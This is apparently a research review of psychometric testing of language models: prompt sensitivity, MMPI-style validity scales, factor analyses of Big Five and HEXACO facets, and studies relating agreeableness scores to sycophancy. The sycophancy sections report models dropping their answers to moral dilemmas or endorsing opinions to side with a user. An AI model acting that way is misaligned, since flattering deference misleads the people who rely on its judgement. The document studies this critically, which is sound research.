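A stable average under one prompt does not guarantee the same average under another. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues with 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wordings, languages, answer labels and item orders. According to Okada and colleagues, that experiment found some stability, while two other groups found that small changes of prompt or format altered the answers substantially. These findings are compatible because an average over thousands of combinations can be stable even if individual combinations differ. Most studies of chat models use only a few combinations, so a difference between two models' facet scores is convincing only if it is larger than both the spread between prompts and the spread between repeats.

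A good retest coefficient does not show that a model's behaviour is equally stable. *CAPE* and most other studies of order effects use only questionnaires, but *Stable Personas* (2026) compares models' self-ratings with observer ratings over long conversations in which the models played assigned characters. Between the 6th and the 18th turn, the average self-rating changed by 0.2 points or less. Over the same conversations, observers' ratings of the characters with the most intense traits fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the format of the character description. The models kept describing the character they had been assigned while acting less and less like it. A default assistant has no character description to repeat, so the result may not apply to it.

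### Validity scales from a clinical inventory

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements, includes checks of this kind. One of its validity scales, TRIN, detects respondents who answer "true" to contradictory statements. Another, VRIN, counts inconsistent answers to pairs of related statements. The lie scale detects denials of small faults that nearly everyone has, and the defensiveness scale detects subtler attempts to appear well adjusted.

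*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) adapted the MMPI for language models, which answered as 100 characters with short biographies. Falcon 7B Instruct answered "true" 96% of the time, so its profile was invalid on the MMPI's TRIN scale and the researchers excluded it. Models with a VRIN score above 80, the usual cut-off for people, also gave untrustworthy results, and Cronbach's alpha began to fall once VRIN passed 60. An ordinary agreeableness inventory would have scored all these models without any warning.

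The lie and defensiveness scales are harder to interpret. The table compares base models with their tuned versions. A score of 50 is the average for the language models in the study, not for people, and 10 points is one standard deviation.

| Model | Lie, base | Lie, tuned | Defensiveness, base | Defensiveness, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54 | 67 | 51 | 64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54 | 57 | 53 | 58 |
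| Gemma 7B | 51 | 42 | 47 | 42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 52 | 39 | 54 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 46 | 62 | 46 | 62 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66 | 59 | 62 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38 | 54 | 39 | 52 |

Both scores are higher after tuning in five of the seven pairs and lower in the other two. The increases fit the idea that tuning teaches models to present themselves well, but a tuned model may also deny small faults because it really has fewer of them, as with the Marlowe-Crowne item. The prompt may also have raised the scores by mentioning a "test result", since Salecha and colleagues found that naming the test was enough to shift GPT-4's answers. Vasiliuk and colleagues report that models with higher defensiveness scores wrote longer answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions, with correlations of .74 and .81 on two benchmarks. Defensiveness has no obvious link to answer length, so the scale may measure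 something else in a language model.

The consistency scales are the part of the MMPI worth copying, because using them requires no assumptions about what a normal respondent is like. The MMPI does not measure agreeableness, but a researcher can build similar checks from an agreeableness inventory's items. A model fails a small version of TRIN if it agrees both that it "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" and that it "Can be cold and uncaring", and a small version of VRIN if it calls itself compassionate but reports little sympathy for others. Because each facet has only four items, these checks work better across the whole inventory than within one facet. The researcher has to choose the cut-off before looking at the scores.

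## Testing whether the facets are separate dimensions in a model

A model can give stable, unbiased answers and still have no separate facets. If its answers to all the agreeableness items rise and fall together, its compassion and trust scores are noisy measurements of the same quantity. Psychologists use factor analysis to test whether a set of items measures one dimension or several. The method needs many respondents who differ from one another, and it is not obvious what should count as a respondent when testing language models.

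### Factors and loadings

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between items. If people who call themselves compassionate also tend to call themselves helpful, a single trait, or factor, may lie behind both answers. An exploratory analysis searches for a small set of factors that could produce all the correlations. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher states beforehand which items belong to which factor and checks how closely that arrangement reproduces the data.

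A loading measures how strongly an item depends on a factor. When the scores are standardized and the factors are uncorrelated, the loading equals the correlation between the item and the factor, and its square is the share of the item's variation that the factor explains. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether human tests suit AI at all, reports loadings for the BFI-2 openness item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In 470 people, the item loads .60 on openness and between −.03 and .22 on the other four domains. In 100 sets of answers from GPT-4, it loads only .25 on openness, about the same as on neuroticism (.24). Openness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item and about 6% in GPT-4's. Adding the squares of all five loadings shows that the five factors together explain 42% of the variation for people and 18% for GPT-4.

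In people, most BFI-2 items load mainly on their own domain, and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign. Each domain is divided into facets, such as compassion and trust within agreeableness. Suppose every item loads .7 on its facet. Two compassion items then correlate at .7 × .7 = .49, while a compassion item and a trust item correlate at .7 × .7 × φ, where φ is the correlation between the two facets. If φ = .6, the second correlation is .29. If φ = 1, it is .49, the same as for two compassion items, and there is no reason to score the two facets separately.

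### What a comparison of means assumes

Comparing a model's score with a human norm requires measurement invariance, which the psychometrician William Meredith defined as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, F is their distribution, ξ is the trait, y is any level of it, and g is the group (people or models). Among respondents with the same trait level, knowing the group must not help predict the answers.

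The simplest version treats the answer to item i as a straight line plus noise:

X = α + λξ + ε

The intercept α is the average answer at a trait level of zero, λ is the loading and ε is the noise. If κ is a group's average trait level, the difference between the average answers of models and people is

(α_model − α_human) + (λ_model κ_model − λ_human κ_human)

The difference in mean item scores reduces to λ(κ_model − κ_human), a true difference in the trait, only if both groups share the same intercept α and loading λ. For example, on the HEXACO patience item about having a quick temper, α after reverse-scoring might be 4.6 for a chat model, which has no temper, and 3.3 for people. The model would then score 1.3 points higher even if it were no more patient than the average person.

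Psychologists test invariance in steps. First, the factor structure found in humans has to fit each group separately. Equal loadings across groups then give metric invariance, and equal loadings and intercepts give scalar invariance, which is needed to compare means. Strict invariance also requires equal residual variances. In the studies that tried this with chat models, the models did not meet the first requirement.

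### The BFI-2 experiment

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, collecting 100 completed questionnaires in each of three set-ups. In the first, the model played a different character for each questionnaire and saw each item in a new conversation. In the second, it played the same characters but answered all the items in one conversation. In the third, it played no character, and the researchers fixed its answer to the first item at one of the five options before having it answer the other 59.

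They also tried the test without characters or a fixed first answer. Most items then received the same answer every time, even when they set the GPT models' temperature to 1, so those items could not correlate with anything.

No model showed the human five-factor pattern in any setup. GPT-4's loadings partly separated the positively keyed items from the reverse-keyed ones. When Llama 2 was given no characters, its answers formed two components instead of five.

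The researchers then ran confirmatory analyses. The table gives the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the fit of the proposed arrangement with that of one in which all items are unrelated. A CFI of .95 or more is acceptable. The language models were playing characters. All columns except the last are averages over the five domains.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per domain | CFI, three facets per domain | CFI, all five domains at once |
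|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, one conversation | .94 | .49 | .61 | .32 |
| Llama 2, separate conversations | .85 | .47 | .46 | .29 |
| GPT-3.5, one conversation | .72 | .74 | .39 | .36 |
| GPT-3.5, separate conversations | .70 | .51 | .39 | .24 |
| GPT-4, one conversation | .92 | .78 | .55 | .58 |
| GPT-4, separate conversations | .90 | .74 | .50 | .53 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 | .71 (another inventory) |

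Llama 2 had the highest alpha and one of the worst fits, so a high alpha is weak evidence that the items have the intended structure. Human answers also fall short of the .95 standard for fit. Soto and John raised the fit of human answers to about .95 by adding a factor for agree bias to the three facets, but the same analysis produced no solution for any of the language models.

The three-facet column seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing BFI-2 facets in chat models. Splitting each domain into facets improved the fit for people from .79 to .90 but worsened it for GPT-4 from .78 to .55. At first sight, this suggests that the facets exist in people but not in GPT-4.

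That reading goes too far, because Sühr and colleagues fixed the correlations between the facets at zero. In people, the agreeableness facets correlate at .43 to .48, so a statistical model of unrelated facets should fit their answers badly. The human figure of .90 comes from Soto and John's own analysis, which probably let the facets correlate. If so, the language models were tested more strictly. GPT-4's poor fit does show that its facets are not independent, but they could be distinct and correlated, as in people, or a single dimension. The averages also don't show whether agreeableness differs from the other four domains.

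### Repeated answers and invented characters

Peereboom and colleagues ran similar analyses on the HEXACO-60 but gave the models no characters to play. They collected roughly 400 sets of answers per model from the same prompt, so the answers varied only because of temperature and chance. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out any factor analysis. The confirmatory analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 between factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo and reached no solution for GPT-4. The same analysis fitted the answers of the 365 people only moderately (CFI .75).

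An exploratory analysis of people's answers gave seven mostly sensible factors. In GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different domains, as agree bias would produce. GPT-4 also had two small factors that matched the theory, one with a few honesty-humility items and one with a few emotionality items. To check whether mixing temperatures had disrupted the structure, the researchers collected another 401 sets of answers at each of ten fixed temperatures. They found no sensible structure in those answers either.

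This is good evidence that one assistant's repeated answers do not form the six HEXACO dimensions, but weaker evidence about differences between assistants. If one person filled in the HEXACO 400 times in an afternoon, the small changes between forms would probably not form six dimensions either.

A model's answers vary more when it rates different characters. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, repeated the 2004 study of personality words by Ashton, Lee and Goldberg with 310 characters instead of 310 people. GPT-4 wrote a short biography for each character, with occupations matched to the census of England and Wales, and then rated the character on 1,710 adjectives. A six-factor solution, like the one in the human study, was poor because three of the factors had negative alphas. Ten factors worked best, with an average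 alpha of .73.

Agreeableness fell largely within one of these ten factors. That factor (alpha .93) covered disagreeableness, with words such as "sharp-tongued" and "abrasive", and its scores correlated −.87 with the characters' HEXACO-100 agreeableness. The correlation was about the same when Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−.87) or Phi-4 (−.88) answered the questionnaire as the same characters, but only −.36 when the small Llama 3.2 3B did.

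The results also weakly suggest that soft-heartedness may be partly separate from quarrelsomeness in GPT-4's characters. "Tender-hearted" and "altruistic" were among the leading words of a different factor, which Mercer and colleagues labelled unsentimentality, but the two words' loadings were only −.36 and −.29. Lee and Ashton similarly keep altruism out of HEXACO agreeableness.

The structure also depended on who the characters were. A second set, mostly professionals such as architects and entrepreneurs, produced eight factors, none of them about honesty. Mercer and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 had given these characters only mild faults, such as poor time management. A researcher could therefore make a dimension appear or disappear by rewriting the biographies.

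### The case for valid scores

Serapio-García and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion from their 18 models and 1,250 prompts per model. They compared each model's scores on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI. If both inventories measure agreeableness, their agreeableness scores should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and more strongly than agreeableness on one correlates with, say, extraversion on the other (discriminant validity). These are the average correlations over the five domains:

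| Model | Same domain | Different domains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | .00 | .03 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | .80 | .39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .55 |
| GPT-4o mini | .81 | .38 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 |

The base models failed completely, but the larger tuned models did well. Their characters who scored high on agreeableness scored low on a questionnaire about aggression, as agreeable people do.

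The researchers chose not to rely on factor analysis because, they argued, they were not building a new test, and 50 biographies, each combined with 25 wordings of the prompt, did not supply enough random variation. They still ran an exploratory factor analysis "with great caution". In GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, more than 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor. In Llama 2 7B Chat and Mixtral, fewer than 45% did.

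Llama 2 70B Chat showed good convergent validity in this study but had a CFI of about .3 in the BFI-2 experiment. These results are compatible because agreeableness scores from two inventories can correlate strongly even if the model has no separate dimension of agreeableness. If a model divides characters only into pleasant and unpleasant ones, for example, a pleasant character will score high on agreeableness in both inventories. Such a model would also produce correlations between different domains. Those correlations were about .4 to .55, which suggests that a good deal of the variation is of this general kind.

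Both studies also describe characters. An answer to an item can be broken down as

x = μ + m + c + e

where μ is the average over all models, m is the amount by which a particular model differs from it, c is the effect of the character and e is chance. Serapio-García and colleagues kept the model fixed and studied c. Peereboom and colleagues kept the model fixed and used no characters, so they analysed e. Someone who wants to know whether more compassionate assistants are safer needs to study m. Each of the three terms has its own pattern of correlations, and five clean factors in one would not imply five in another. An actor who plays misers and nurses convincingly has shown an understanding of how traits go together, but has revealed little about the actor's own generosity.

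Developers can even train the human pattern into c. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, trained small add-on modules for two open models on the questionnaire answers of 15,775 people. The modules take five numbers, one for each Big Five domain, and make the model answer as a person with that profile would. The researchers compared the resulting loadings with human ones using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional:

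congruence = Σab / √(Σa² Σb²)

Here a and b are an item's loadings in the two groups. Congruence was about .85, the conventional threshold for fair similarity, on items left out of training, and about .80 on the BFI-2. Describing the characters in the prompt produced only about half as much congruence on the left-out items. Milano and Marocco acknowledge that they built part of the structure in, because they drew the five numbers from human data. Simulated people can thus show a human-like structure, but this is not evidence about the personality of the assistant that simulates them.

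### One respondent or a population

A chat model can be thought of as a single respondent whose repeated answers vary a little, or as a population, because it learned from the writing of millions of people and can answer as any of them. Peereboom and colleagues assume the model is a population, since nobody can validate an inventory on one individual. Sühr and colleagues treat each model as an individual when they measure agree bias and as a population when they look for factors.

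The choice of rows for a factor analysis should depend on how the score will be used. A social scientist who wants simulated survey participants is interested in a population of characters. A company choosing between two assistants is interested in the models themselves, as is anyone studying whether agreeableness correlates with sycophancy, so they need a factor analysis with many different models as its rows.

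Such analyses now exist, and they do not show the human dimensions. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variance in those scores. The absolute correlations with this component were .93 for the HEXACO score, .95 for an empathy questionnaire and .91 for a social desirability scale. Because their scores overlap so much, these questionnaires are very unlikely to be measuring distinct human traits in the models.

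The component seems to reflect two tendencies. Models at one end were more likely to endorse statements about feelings and bodily experience, while models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. Items that human raters judged to be about inner life were more closely tied to the first end, even after adjusting for desirability. However, the raters' six judgments about each item explained only 22% of the differences between items, which leaves much of the component unexplained.

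Two facets can appear to be separate dimensions because the items for one describe feelings and the items for the other describe conduct. The compassion item "Feels little sympathy for others" describes a feeling, while the respectfulness item "Starts arguments with others" describes conduct. If two models are equally considerate but one denies having feelings, that model will score lower on compassion only. A factor analysis across models might then separate compassion from respectfulness cleanly, but the researcher would have measured which models deny having feelings. Agree bias can also make facets with unbalanced keying appear separate, and Meyer and colleagues found that it accounts for more of the differences between models than the traits do.

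Pooling the models assumes that an inventory works the same way in all of them, and it may not. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five models answered a learning-strategies questionnaire that should have five factors. A standard procedure for choosing the number of factors gave four for Gemini, five for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for LLaMa. The questionnaire doesn't measure personality, but the same problem could arise with an agreeableness inventory.

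### Whether to drop human tests

In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop AI-specific ones. A human test is calibrated on a defined human population, and its items come from a theory about how people differ. They compare testing AI this way to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died. They also suggest that some parts of human personality may be meaningless for language models, and give trust, a facet of agreeableness, as one of two examples.

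They also object that similar average scores are weak evidence. Human averages often lie near the middle of the scale, and a model that gives the same answer to every item of a balanced inventory also scores near the middle. A theory gains support from passing a test it could easily have failed, and comparing averages is not such a test.

The argument is convincing against statements such as "GPT-4 is more agreeable than 91% of people", which need invariance, but less so as a reason to abandon the inventories. The worked example with the openness item compares differences between 470 people with differences between 100 repeats of one model, and the authors concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. If GPT-4 is instead treated as one respondent, the example does not test the item. The authors also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

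A facet score may still be useful without invariance. A score on the compassion items, for example, might predict refusals of harmful requests even if it does not measure compassion in the human sense. The position paper likewise allows that benchmarks can be useful for ranking models even if they do not measure intelligence. Facet scores could be used the same way if someone shows that their rankings of models predict something.

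AI-specific tests also need validation. The questionnaire that Contreras built from assistant behaviours is close to what the position paper calls for, and its five factors reappeared when he split the answers in half or left out any one developer, with one weak exception. Guardedness was almost unrelated to the other four factors, including deference (correlations of .09 or less). Caution about ambiguous requests and a tendency to withhold judgment are therefore separate dimensions in how models describe themselves, which is roughly the separation that agreeableness facets were supposed to provide. None of the factors correlated significantly with any BFI domain after correction for the number of tests. However, a strict confirmatory analysis fitted badly here as well (CFI .53), and replacing the human items did not solve the more important problem, which is that the scores barely tracked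 how the models behaved.

### What the facets need

A researcher who scores agreeableness facets in a chat model relies on a division that psychologists found in people. If even the five domains do not separate in the model, the researcher cannot assume that the human evidence for that division applies to it. The facets might still be distinct, since two narrow tendencies can differ clearly within a badly defined domain, but showing this requires direct evidence from models. No study covered here tested the facets of agreeableness on their own.

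Before fitting any factor model, a researcher can check whether two facet scores are distinguishable at all. Random error in two scores weakens the correlation between them, and a standard formula estimates what it would be without the error:

corrected r = r / √(α₁ α₂)

In this formula, α₁ and α₂ are the Cronbach's alphas of the two facets. Suppose compassion and respectfulness correlate at .60 across 40 models, with alphas of .70 and .65. The corrected correlation is .60 / √(.70 × .65) = .89. The two scores would measure nearly the same thing, and reporting both in a table would falsely suggest extra detail. With a raw correlation of .30, the corrected figure would be .44, and separate scores would make sense.

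The alphas of balanced scales, computed across models, may be close to zero, as Meyer and colleagues found. The formula is useless in that case because the models do not differ reliably on the facet.

If the facets pass this check, a confirmatory analysis can compare a single agreeableness factor with three facets that are allowed to correlate. The BFI-2 experiment did not make this comparison. Serapio-García and colleagues have published answers to the 300-item IPIP-NEO, which would allow a first attempt with six facets of ten items each. This attempt would show whether GPT-4o can play a character who is sympathetic but quarrelsome. Analyzing the assistants themselves requires one row of data per model, and even 50 models is a small sample.

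## Testing agreeableness scores against measured sycophancy

Researchers have tested whether agreeableness scores predict sycophancy by comparing them with how often a model sides with the user. The correlations range from .87 to −.48, and several are close to zero. All of them concern agreeableness as a whole. One study used items from four facets but combined them into a single score, so the predictions made earlier for flexibility, trust and compassion remain untested.

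### Moral dilemmas and a user who disagrees

Han and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people answered a question after hearing others give the wrong answer. Each model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answered it again with an added comment from a user who preferred the opposite answer "because I think this is the more ethical choice". The sycophancy score is the percentage of dilemmas on which the model switched to the user's answer. They tested twelve tuned models, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

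The researchers used each model's self-reported Big Five and self-regulation scores to predict its sycophancy. Across all 12 models, the coefficient for agreeableness was 0.91 and not significant. It was −10.46 for the six small models and +6.61 for the six large ones, both with p < .01. Higher self-reported agreeableness was therefore associated with less sycophancy in the small models and more in the large ones.

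The data are too thin to conclude that the human pattern emerges with size. Each group had six models and the regression had six traits, so differences between the models could not separate the effect of one trait from the effects of the others. The regression also had terms for temperature and prompt but, as described, none for the model, so repeated answers from one model would count as independent evidence, and one or two unusual models could determine the sign. Within the Llama and Qwen families, both coefficients were negative and neither was significant.

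A second experiment changed agreeableness directly. The researchers gave the models persona prompts with keywords such as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", using three prompt styles with three sets of keywords each. They then used logistic regression to predict from the scores whether a persona had been present. For self-reported agreeableness, the coefficients ran from about 3.6 to 4.4, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the model had a persona by 37 to 81, with the other traits held constant. For sycophancy, the coefficients ran from −0.05 to 0.32, which multiplies the odds by 0.95 to 1.38. The highest coefficient was statistically significant, so one prompt style may have had a small effect.

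Part of this striking contrast comes from the experiment's design. A model told that it is compassionate and cooperative can score high on agreeableness items just by repeating that description. The keywords also come mostly from the caring side of the trait. None of the keyword sets included instructions to avoid arguments or yield when someone disagrees, and a compassionate adviser has no particular reason to adopt a stranger's verdict on a moral dilemma. The experiment therefore tests whether compassion produces sycophancy better than it tests whether a readiness to give way does.

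The behavioural measure also has limits. The dilemmas have no correct answer, so a model that changes its answer may have treated the user's opinion as a reason to reconsider. The answer may also have changed by chance, especially at a higher temperature. Repeating each dilemma without the user's comment would show how often answers change by chance. The second prompt states the user's opinion but does not mention the model's first answer, so the test measures something closer to deferring to a claim in the prompt than to dropping an answer after an objection, two behaviours that Yao and colleagues distinguished.

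### The human evidence for a link

Han and colleagues expected a positive relationship because they took agreeable people to be more sycophantic, but much of the research they cite for this concerns other behaviour. Roulin and Bourdage (2017) and Van Iddekinge, McFarland and Raymark (2007) studied impression management in job interviews, where candidates try to make themselves look good or flatter the interviewer. Nettle and Liddle (2008), cited when the persona experiment is introduced, related agreeableness to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel.

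Flattering an interviewer to get a job is quite different from abandoning a moral judgement because someone disagrees. On the HEXACO, such flattery would count towards low honesty-humility rather than high agreeableness. The claim that agreeable people yield more in an Asch-style test therefore needs more direct support than these studies offer, and a model that doesn't show this pattern may still be consistent with human psychology.

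Any link between agreeableness and sycophancy in people is also likely to be weak. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours in people rarely exceed about .20, which accounts for 4% of the variation. Even if the two were related in a language model exactly as they are in people, the model's sycophancy would still be hard to predict from its questionnaire score.

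### Agreeable and disagreeable characters

The strongest correlations come from *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, which compares 275 invented characters instead of assistants. The characters range from a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing factories to a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse. Each of 13 open models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, rated every character on 40 items covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. Half the items in each facet are reverse-keyed, so any bias toward agreeing with the items should largely cancel out.

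Each model then played each character and responded to 4,950 opinions, such as the view that schools should abolish grades. Each opinion ended with a request for agreement, and the model had to begin its reply with one of four labels. "Agree" scored 1, "partially agree" and "partially disagree" both scored 0.5, and "disagree" scored 0. The character's sycophancy score is the average over all the opinions. The researchers also gave the opinions to each model without a character.

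Nine of the 13 models showed a significant positive correlation between a character's agreeableness and its sycophancy. The table gives the results for eight of the 13. The two middle columns split the characters at the median agreeableness score.

| Model | Correlation | Sycophancy, less agreeable half | Sycophancy, more agreeable half | Sycophancy, no character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .87 | .010 | .091 | .36 |
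| OLMo 3 7B | .85 | .032 | .090 | .12 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | .80 | .014 | .059 | .17 |
| Mistral 7B | .57 | .246 | .328 | .46 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | .22 | .394 | .418 | .48 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | .01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −.20 | .616 | .567 | .37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −.48 | .410 | .395 | .39 |

The differences in behaviour are small even where the correlations are high. On a sycophancy scale from 0 to 1, the more agreeable half in Llama 3.1 8B scored only .081 higher than the less agreeable half. The largest difference in any model was .082, in Mistral 7B. In GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation was −.48 but the difference was only .015. Small differences can produce a high correlation if they are consistent. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, so no correlation could appear.

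The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was lower than the ordinary correlation for Llama 3.1 8B (.58 versus .87) and Phi-4 Mini (.40 versus .68). These gaps suggest that characters with extreme scores contribute a good deal to the ordinary correlation, and that agreeableness predicts the order of the characters in between less well.

The abstract of *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, also overstates the largest effect. It gives a Cohen's d of 2.33, meaning that the two halves' averages differ by 2.33 standard deviations. The introduction attributes this figure to SmolLM3 3B, but the results give that model a d of 0.46. The largest value in the results is 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B. SmolLM3's two halves averaged .198 and .146, and the standard deviation across all its characters was .12. Dividing the difference between the averages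 by this standard deviation gives about 0.43, so 0.46 is almost certainly the correct value for SmolLM3.

### Characters against the default assistant

In all nine models with a positive correlation, the characters were on average less sycophantic than the same model with no character. Even the more agreeable half of Llama 3.1 8B's characters scored .091, compared with .36 for the default assistant, so giving this model a kind character would have lowered its sycophancy score by about three quarters. Among the other models, Gemma 3 1B was the clearest exception, since playing a character raised its average from .37 to .59.

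The researchers suggest that a character gives the model something to anchor its behaviour, but the scoring could also explain the result. An assistant that answers "partially disagree" to every opinion scores .50, although it has never fully agreed with anyone. The default Llama's .36 could come from cautious, two-sided answers, which a character with firm views would give less often. The share of each label would show whether the default assistant flatters more or just hedges more.

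The study's own measure of this change, the Trait-Truthfulness Gap, does not help. It is

TTG = (S_character − S_default) × (1 + A)

where S is a sycophancy score and A is the character's agreeableness from 0 to 1. Suppose two characters both score .30 below the default, one with an A of .2 and the other with an A of .8. Their gaps are −.36 and −.54. The second looks more truthful only because it is more agreeable, although the two behave identically. The simple difference between the two sycophancy scores is a better measure.

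A character may also agree with an opinion because it fits the character's description, which is not sycophancy. The drug company executive would presumably endorse an opinion in favour of high drug prices whoever expressed it. To separate conviction from sycophancy, a tester could present each opinion and its opposite in separate conversations and count how often a character agrees with both. The paper also refers readers to an appendix for a check of the automatic scoring against human annotations, but the appendix contains only the scoring rules.

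With ten items per facet, the researchers could have correlated each facet with sycophancy separately and produced the first facet results for it, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports these correlations. If sycophancy is mainly a matter of giving way, cooperation and trust should correlate with it more strongly than sympathy does. The released code and data may make the comparison possible, but the characters may not suit it, because the published examples differ mainly in how much they care about other people. Separating the facets would require characters such as a sympathetic nurse who argues with everyone and a callous banker who avoids every quarrel.

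### Asking about the behaviour itself

Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the dilemma study, asked whether a broad trait was the wrong thing to measure. They compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions to do a specific thing predict whether they do it. In this theory, intentions depend on attitudes, perceived social pressure and perceived control. In people, stated intention and behaviour correlate at about .47.

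Eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, answered both kinds of question and judged 52 moral dilemmas, again with a user who contradicted their first answer. Each specific question concerned one of two policies, either using independent judgement or deferring when uncertain. The behavioural score counted the answers a model kept for the first policy and the answers it changed for the second. The correlations describe variation within one model across 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, each tested with both policies.

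When the questions and dilemmas were in one conversation, stated intention correlated .47 with behaviour (95% confidence interval .39 to .53). Perceived social pressure, which the researchers had expected to matter most for sycophancy, correlated only .19, and Big Five agreeableness correlated .06 (−.09 to .21). When the questions and dilemmas were in separate conversations, the correlation for intention fell to −.07, indistinguishable from zero. Giving the models 30 different characters to play raised it only to .09.

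The questions seem to have caused the fall by changing the models' behaviour. In separate conversations, the models switched to the user's answer on 55% of dilemmas on average. In the same conversation, they switched on 0% after answering questions about independent judgement and on 43% after questions about deferring. The researchers had not told the models to judge independently or to defer. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 changed most. They deferred on most dilemmas without the independence questions and almost never after them.

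These shifts also explain much of the .47 correlation. Suppose a model states a strong intention to use independent judgement and does so every time, but states only a moderate intention to defer and does so 43% of the time. Pooling the two policies gives a positive correlation, even if stated intention predicts nothing within either policy. Kocielnik and colleagues found such clusters in their plots. They also subtracted each model's scores under one policy from its scores under the other, at the same settings, and correlated the changes in stated intention with the changes in behaviour. The correlation was −.02, so larger changes in stated intention did not go with larger changes in behaviour.

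Even an ordinary personality questionnaire reduced switching. Models that answered the Big Five items in the same conversation as the dilemmas changed their answers on only 17% of the dilemmas, compared with 55% when the dilemmas were given alone. None of the Big Five items mentions the dilemmas or tells the model to resist a user. A tester who gives the inventory and the sycophancy test in one conversation could conclude that a model is far less sycophantic than it will be with users. Giving them in separate conversations avoids this problem.

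### How little the agreeableness scores varied

The correlation of .06 is weaker evidence against a link between agreeableness and sycophancy than it looks. Within each model, the agreeableness scores varied too little to predict much, even if they are related to behaviour. Changing the random seed or the temperature barely changes how a model describes itself, and the average within-model standard deviation was only 0.13 points on the five-point scale. Having the models play the 30 characters raised it to 0.16.

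The researchers reject this explanation because Big Five scores did not pile up at either end of the scale and the models differed consistently from one another. Both points are true, but they do not show that agreeableness varied enough within each model, and the correlation of .06 is based on that within-model variation. Reliability was also only moderate, with an average Cronbach's alpha of .61 for the agreeableness items in this condition.

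Someone choosing between assistants needs to know whether more agreeable models are also more sycophantic. Kocielnik and colleagues estimated this relationship separately and found a standardised coefficient of −0.27, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.38, so the data are compatible with both a strong negative relationship and a moderate positive one. They suggest that differences between models' self-reports may still help with model selection. Their results do not establish this for sycophancy, since the corresponding intervals for intention and perceived social pressure also include zero.

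### Sycophancy inside the model

Jain and colleagues compared patterns of activity inside four small Llama and Qwen models instead of using questionnaires. For each HEXACO domain, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts, one high in the trait and one low. The difference between the model's average internal activity on the two kinds of prompt gives a direction for the trait. They found a direction for sycophancy in the same way, then calculated the cosine similarity between directions, which has the same formula as Tucker's congruence coefficient. The similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

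Sycophancy was closest to extraversion, not agreeableness. It had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality, but was noticeably similar to honesty-humility. The last result is odd, since flatterers should score low on honesty-humility. The researchers think modesty may explain it.

HEXACO agreeableness is largely about patience and forgiveness, so a weaker match with sycophancy is not surprising. The match with extraversion may reflect tone, since extraverted and sycophantic replies can both be enthusiastic. Excitement is one of the three groups of items on the Social Sycophancy Scale. If the contrasting prompts for each trait also differ in enthusiasm, both directions will include it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they need more varied prompts to keep the traits from becoming entangled.

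Two traits can have similar directions without one causing the other. To test whether extraversion causes sycophancy, the researchers would have to add the extraversion direction to the model's activity and count how often the model sided with the user. They plan such experiments but report none, and they had not yet built the directions needed to test their facet combinations. One domain-level formula they suggest, agreeableness minus conscientiousness, fits poorly with the finding that conscientiousness has almost no similarity to sycophancy.

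### Why the results disagree

The studies use the same two words for different comparisons.

| Comparison | What makes agreeableness vary | Measure of sycophancy | Link with agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, default models | 12 models and their settings | Switching on a moral dilemma | Negative in small models, positive in large ones |
| Han and colleagues, personas | Agreeable persona or none | Switching on a moral dilemma | Close to zero |
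| *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* | 275 characters within each model | Agreeing with an opinion | Positive in 9 of 13 models |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Settings within each model | Switching on a moral dilemma | Close to zero |
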